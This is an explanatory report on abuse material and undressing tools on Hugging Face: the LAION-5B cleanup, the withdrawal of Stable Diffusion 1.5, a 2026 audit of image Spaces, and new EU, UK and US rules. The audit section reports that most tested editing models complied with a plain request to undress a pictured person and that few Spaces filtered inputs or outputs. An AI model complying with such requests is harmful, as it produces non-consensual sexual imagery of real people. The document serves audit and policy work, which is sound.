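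Hugging Face's role is harder to trace. Before LAION acted, 404 Media asked the company whether it would take action against datasets found to link to CSAM, and a spokesperson answered "Yes". The spokesperson said the Hub scanned content after people shared it and also relied on user reports. The company said LAION-5B posed "additional challenges" because it contained links to outside content. The spokesperson didn't say whether the scans included hash matching or checked the images behind links.

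404 Media reported that copies of the dataset were still circulating in December 2023, including on the Hub. LAION could delete its own repositories but not other people's. In 2025, after finding abuse images in another research dataset, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection recommended that anyone distributing datasets or models give users a way to report illegal content.

If LAION had deleted only the links to CSAM and published the rest, anyone could have used the Hub's record of changes to compare the two versions and obtain a list of those links. LAION therefore removed many harmless entries at the same time.

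The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) cleaned it by comparing hashes from three partners with hashes it had computed in early 2023, so its staff never had to open a suspect link.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
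| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches total 2,861, but LAION removed only 2,236 links, probably because some were on more than one list. The removed links included the 1,008 that outside experts had validated for Thiel. LAION called 2,236 an upper bound on the links that might lead to abuse images known to its partners, since many were probably dead. It also said this count disproved suggestions that there were many thousands.

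That conclusion goes too far. LAION matched only exact hashes, which miss altered copies, and no hash list includes images that investigators haven't found. Dead links also count when assessing what a model was trained on in 2022. The result is a more solid figure for known files than Thiel's guess, and it is still more than twice the number validated in his report.

LAION issued two versions of the new dataset. The first, "research", leaves out about 65 million entries that had both an "unsafe" score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text. At most about one in 29,000 of these was on the list of matched links, so comparing the old and new datasets is much less useful for finding those links. The second, "research-safe", leaves out about 176 million entries, including most pornography. Both are in gated repositories on the Hub, where users must give their affiliation and agree to use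 the data for research.

LAION also removed links to some legal pictures. Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch had sent it 399 links to photographs that might reveal private information about children. LAION said that only some of them did, but it removed every link that matched. Removing a few hundred links does little about the wider problem Thiel had raised, because a dataset this large still includes many ordinary pictures of children.

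### Runway removes Stable Diffusion 1.5

Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

The most important of these was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway had released in 2022. Runway deleted its repository from the Hub on 29 August 2024, one day before Re-LAION-5B appeared. It described the deletion as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and didn't mention child abuse.

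The timing suggests that outside questions may have been another reason for the removal. In the preceding days, AI safety specialists writing for IEEE Spectrum had asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, and one of them, David Evan Harris, had also contacted Runway. Their article, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), describes the removal as "seemingly in response to our questions". Runway didn't answer their requests for comment, so its motive remains unclear.

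Hugging Face told them that it had not taken the model down. Tousignant, its head of communications, had not directly answered the question about hosting it, but said the company didn't tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a version designed to suppress inappropriate images. The original had been downloaded more than 6 million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator on the Hub, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute. Hugging Face had left it online for eight months after Thiel asked hosts to stop offering it.

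Runway's deletion broke programs that loaded the model by its old name, but users could easily fix them by switching to a copy. When the user aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the page had vanished, a reply recommended another repository on the Hub "with the same content". The Hub still had copies in 2026. One has a *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* with a notice that the repository is a mirror of Runway's deleted one and is not connected with the company. The page also includes code for loading the copy in Diffusers.

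## How the Hub moderates image tools and what the law now requires

Hugging Face can't recall a downloaded model, but it can shut down a Space running on its servers or filter the Space's inputs and outputs. In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics reported that popular image Spaces had almost no filters of their own and that people were trying to use Spaces to undress women in photographs. An EU ban on AI tools that do this took effect on 2 December 2026.

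### The Hub's controls

*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an AI Forensics audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin, reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. An image may not reveal whether it breaks either rule, because a nude image made with consent can look just like one made without it, and a person's age can be hard to judge. A model file may come with no image at all, only a name and a description.

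Hugging Face acts on user reports and says its own team also looks for violations, but journalists found that it had left models for making explicit images of celebrities online. Relying on reports works especially poorly for this kind of abuse because the person in the picture usually doesn't know which model or Space someone used to make it.

Some pages carry a "not safe for work" tag, which warns people who want to avoid adult material but also helps others find it. When Bouchaud and Semenzin searched for Spaces with the tag, the results included tools for undressing people in photographs. They also found posts on the Hub in which users compared undressing services by price, anatomical accuracy and how well they preserved the person's face.

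The login and conditions on a gated repository may deter some people, but they don't affect what users do with the files after downloading them.

The last control is whatever code a Space's author chooses to add. This code can check the prompt and the uploaded photograph before the model runs, and the finished picture before the user sees it.

### The July 2026 audit

For the first part of the audit, AI Forensics collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative tools on 25 June 2026, up to 100 from each. It then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to review the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video, and found that 3% of them checked their outputs, typically with Stable Diffusion's old safety checker, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted.

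These figures cover only filters that the author wrote into the Space. A Space may send requests to an outside service with its own filter, or use a model whose developer trained it to refuse. A Diffusers pipeline can also load the safety checker with an old Stable Diffusion checkpoint, without any mention of it in the Space's code. The share of Spaces with some protection could therefore be higher than 3%.

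The second part tested whether the models themselves would refuse. AI Forensics gave the models behind the image-editing Spaces that the Hub ranked as most relevant an AI-generated picture of a person each, with one plain request to remove clothing. Seven of the top nine complied. Stan notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

The test covered only nine models and one prompt, so it doesn't give a compliance rate for the whole Hub. But the models were prominent, and the testers didn't try to get around any safeguards. The two models that didn't comply might have complied with a differently worded prompt. The result also makes hidden filters a less convincing explanation for the first finding, at least for editing tools, since most of these models had no effective refusal of their own.

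For the third part, AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on the Hub and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces never produced a picture. Every user got an error message, and the researchers kept no account names or network addresses. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, which Google's Gemma 4 model sorted into categories. The audit gives the results as percentages, which convert to these approximate counts:

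| Type of request | Reported share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or sexualize the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognizable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualize were women. Few of the people were recognizable, which is consistent with the sexual deepfakes Cui and colleagues found on 4chan, most of which showed people who weren't celebrities. AI Forensics couldn't establish how many of the people were real, so the 655 requests are not a count of victims.

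### Is 73% a lower bound?

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual. A Space with "nudify" in its name would probably attract more sexual requests. For ordinary image editors, though, the true share could just as well be lower.

One reason is that people whose requests Gemini or ChatGPT has refused have a reason to try unfamiliar Spaces, while someone who wants to restore an old photograph can use those services. A new Space may therefore attract more of the refused users than an established one does.

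The error messages may have raised the share further. A person with an ordinary task might give up after one failure, while someone seeking a nude picture might assume a filter had blocked the request and try several wordings. Removing duplicates would not remove these variations. Because the researchers didn't record accounts, they can't tell how many people made the 1,081 requests.

Classifier errors probably have little effect on the main figure. If Gemma had misclassified 5% of the sexual requests and 5% of the others, the true share would be about 76%. Errors matter much more for the rare category of minors. If Gemma had wrongly flagged just 2% of the sexual requests about adults as involving minors, about 15 of the 53 flagged requests would be mistakes. It may also have missed some requests that did involve minors. The researchers checked a subset by hand but didn't publish an error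 rate.

The experiment is good evidence that people bring many of these requests to ordinary-looking editing Spaces. Even if half of the 655 requests were repeats or mistakes, more than 300 would remain from one week on a few unadvertised demos. But the experiment doesn't reliably show how common such requests are across the Hub.

### Reactions to the audit

AI Forensics gave Hugging Face the findings before publication and included some of the company's feedback in its report without identifying it. Hugging Face appears not to have published its own reply.

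France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). No outcome appears to have become public by early December.

### How much responsibility a host should bear

The argument for holding Hugging Face responsible for undressing tools concerns what it provides to the people who make them, including an audience and free computing. AI Forensics doesn't accuse the company of making the tools itself. More than 18 million people use the site, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The free computing lets someone with no technical skill and no graphics card edit a photograph in a browser. Hugging Face can also remove a Space at once for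 all its users.

In the policy brief *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues make a broader case for duties on hosts. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, who were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. "Associated" is a broad category here, since the search found manipulated images still online for only eight members. For 22, it found a page about the politician that linked to an AI tool.

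The study didn't measure the Hub's part in this, but its criticism of European law applies to the Hub too. Shultz and colleagues argue that the rules take effect only after the harm is done and leave victims to find and report the images. They want hosts, app stores and payment providers to be required to look for abuse themselves, and the EU to act against the misuse of open-weight models.

There are also good reasons not to restrict editing models too broadly. A model that can undress someone in a photograph can also remove a background or repair damage, and about 290 of the requests in AI Forensics' experiment were for ordinary edits like these. Before the EU ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argued that the law should allow nude images that show no real person or that people made with consent. It wanted companies to be liable for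 lacking reasonable safeguards, not for every conceivable misuse.

In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) expects companies to block too much because the possible fines are so large. He also warns that users may turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. Files that disappear from one website often reappear on another, as happened after Civitai banned models of real people.

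Openness also helps safety research. AI Forensics could inspect the filters in hundreds of Spaces because their code was public. Outsiders usually can't do that with a commercial image service.

Most of these objections concern removing models and have less force against filters on Spaces. Hugging Face could require a popular editing Space to block sexual edits of photographs while leaving the underlying model available for download. This wouldn't affect people who run the model at home, but it would stop Hugging Face's computers from making these edits. Filters make mistakes, though, and a strict one would also block some lawful nudes and medical images.

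A model built specifically to undress people in images, or a LoRA for making pornography of a named person, is much harder to defend as a general-purpose tool. Deleting it from the Hub won't eliminate it, but it would make copies harder to find.

### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

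A provider may not put such a system on the EU market or into service in either of two situations:

- Producing the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Safeguards must address foreseeable misuse and let the provider correct observed or reported misuse. The preamble's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and handling complaints. It measures adequacy against the state of the art, so an old safety checker might not be enough. A system intended to make intimate images of real people also needs a reliable way to obtain and prove their consent.

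Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, free or for a fee. A company that only stores the system for someone else doesn't clearly fit this definition. Alexandersson points out that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to prohibited systems.

The simplest case is a Space built to undress people in photographs. That purpose is prohibited unless the Space has a reliable way to obtain and prove consent. The Space's author is the provider, and Hugging Face is more likely to count as a host, even though it supplies the computing. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a host can become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and doesn't act promptly. The Act sets no fixed deadline.

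Stan used the audit to argue that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. But the final law isn't limited to apps, and a working Space is an AI system that people can use.

A general image editor has to meet the second test. If one plain request can undress the person in a photograph, the outcome is foreseeable, and repeated trials could show whether it is reproducible. Whether the editor is legal then depends on its safeguards. A company that runs a demo of its own model is the provider. If an unrelated person builds a Space around a downloaded model, that person is probably the provider. The model's developer could also be responsible if it released a complete, ready-to-use system.

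The preamble treats these people differently according to how much control they keep. It suggests that someone who runs a tool through a website could monitor it for misuse, and says that corrective measures should take into account how a system was released, for example as open source. This gives developers of open models some protection, but it doesn't excuse releasing a system without reasonable safeguards.

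A bare LoRA file is the hardest of the three cases. The prohibitions apply to AI systems, and a LoRA can't make an image until someone combines it with a base model and the software to run it. Someone who combines them and offers the result to others is a provider, but it is less clear whether someone who uploads only the LoRA is one too.

Alexandersson gives two answers that are hard to reconcile. He writes that distributing model weights may not fall under the ban in the same way as offering a finished system, but also that someone who creates a LoRA for undressing people is a provider and may not share it in the EU. The second answer fits the law's aim, though the first is closer to its wording. Even if the second is right, it may not cover many of the LoRAs described earlier, because they reproduce a celebrity's face without any stated sexual purpose. A user can combine one of these with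 a pornographic model, but it would be hard to prove that the uploader intended this.

Loading a LoRA in Diffusers takes very little code. If courts decide that loading one isn't a significant technical change, the base model's developer, too, might have to plan for misuse through LoRAs made by other people.

The regulation prohibits users only from deliberately making the banned material. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, and the 2026 changes kept this exemption, so Alexandersson's claim that deliberately making such material on a home computer is a direct breach is doubtful. Criminal law therefore matters more for private users. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize making sexually explicit deepfakes and then publishing them without consent, but it doesn't require them to punish someone who keeps the pictures private.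 National laws may go further.

### Enforcement in the first days

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and people can file complaints or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A start-up with €10 million in turnover therefore risks at most €700,000.

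On the first day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps. It didn't announce a request to Hugging Face. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Its earlier guidelines on prohibited AI practices aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the law means, so the status of a bare LoRA may remain uncertain until a case reaches the courts.

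The most obvious targets are commercial websites. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that gives new users their first few pictures free and asks only for an email address. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest such sites were still online on 2 December. Most of the biggest sites were accessible in at least two EU countries.

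### British and American rules

Shultz and colleagues report that new rules in Britain and the United States require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours. The American rule, part of the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers pictures and videos, and its deadline runs from a valid request by the person depicted or someone acting for them. It could apply to a sample image on a model's page, but the model file itself is not a picture of anyone.

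The British regulator, Ofcom, has also revised its codes to recommend that certain platforms use hash matching to find illegal intimate images, though this method can't catch a picture that a Space has just made. Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery* reported that Ofcom expected the codes to take effect in autumn 2026, subject to parliamentary approval.

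Other British measures deal with the tools. Recent legislation covers AI undressing software, and Today's Family Lawyer reported on laws that let organizations test AI models for protections against CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. Such testing could reveal a problem before anyone misuses a model, whereas a 48-hour deadline applies only after someone has published a picture.

### The sale to Nvidia

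Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, so the company is due to change owners while these rules are new. The sale has not closed. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. Secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, reports that the deal needs regulatory approval.

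Huang promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every developer and said Nvidia could help improve its safety, but announced no specific changes to moderation. The filing also warns investors that governments could restrict open-source models, which could affect the platform.
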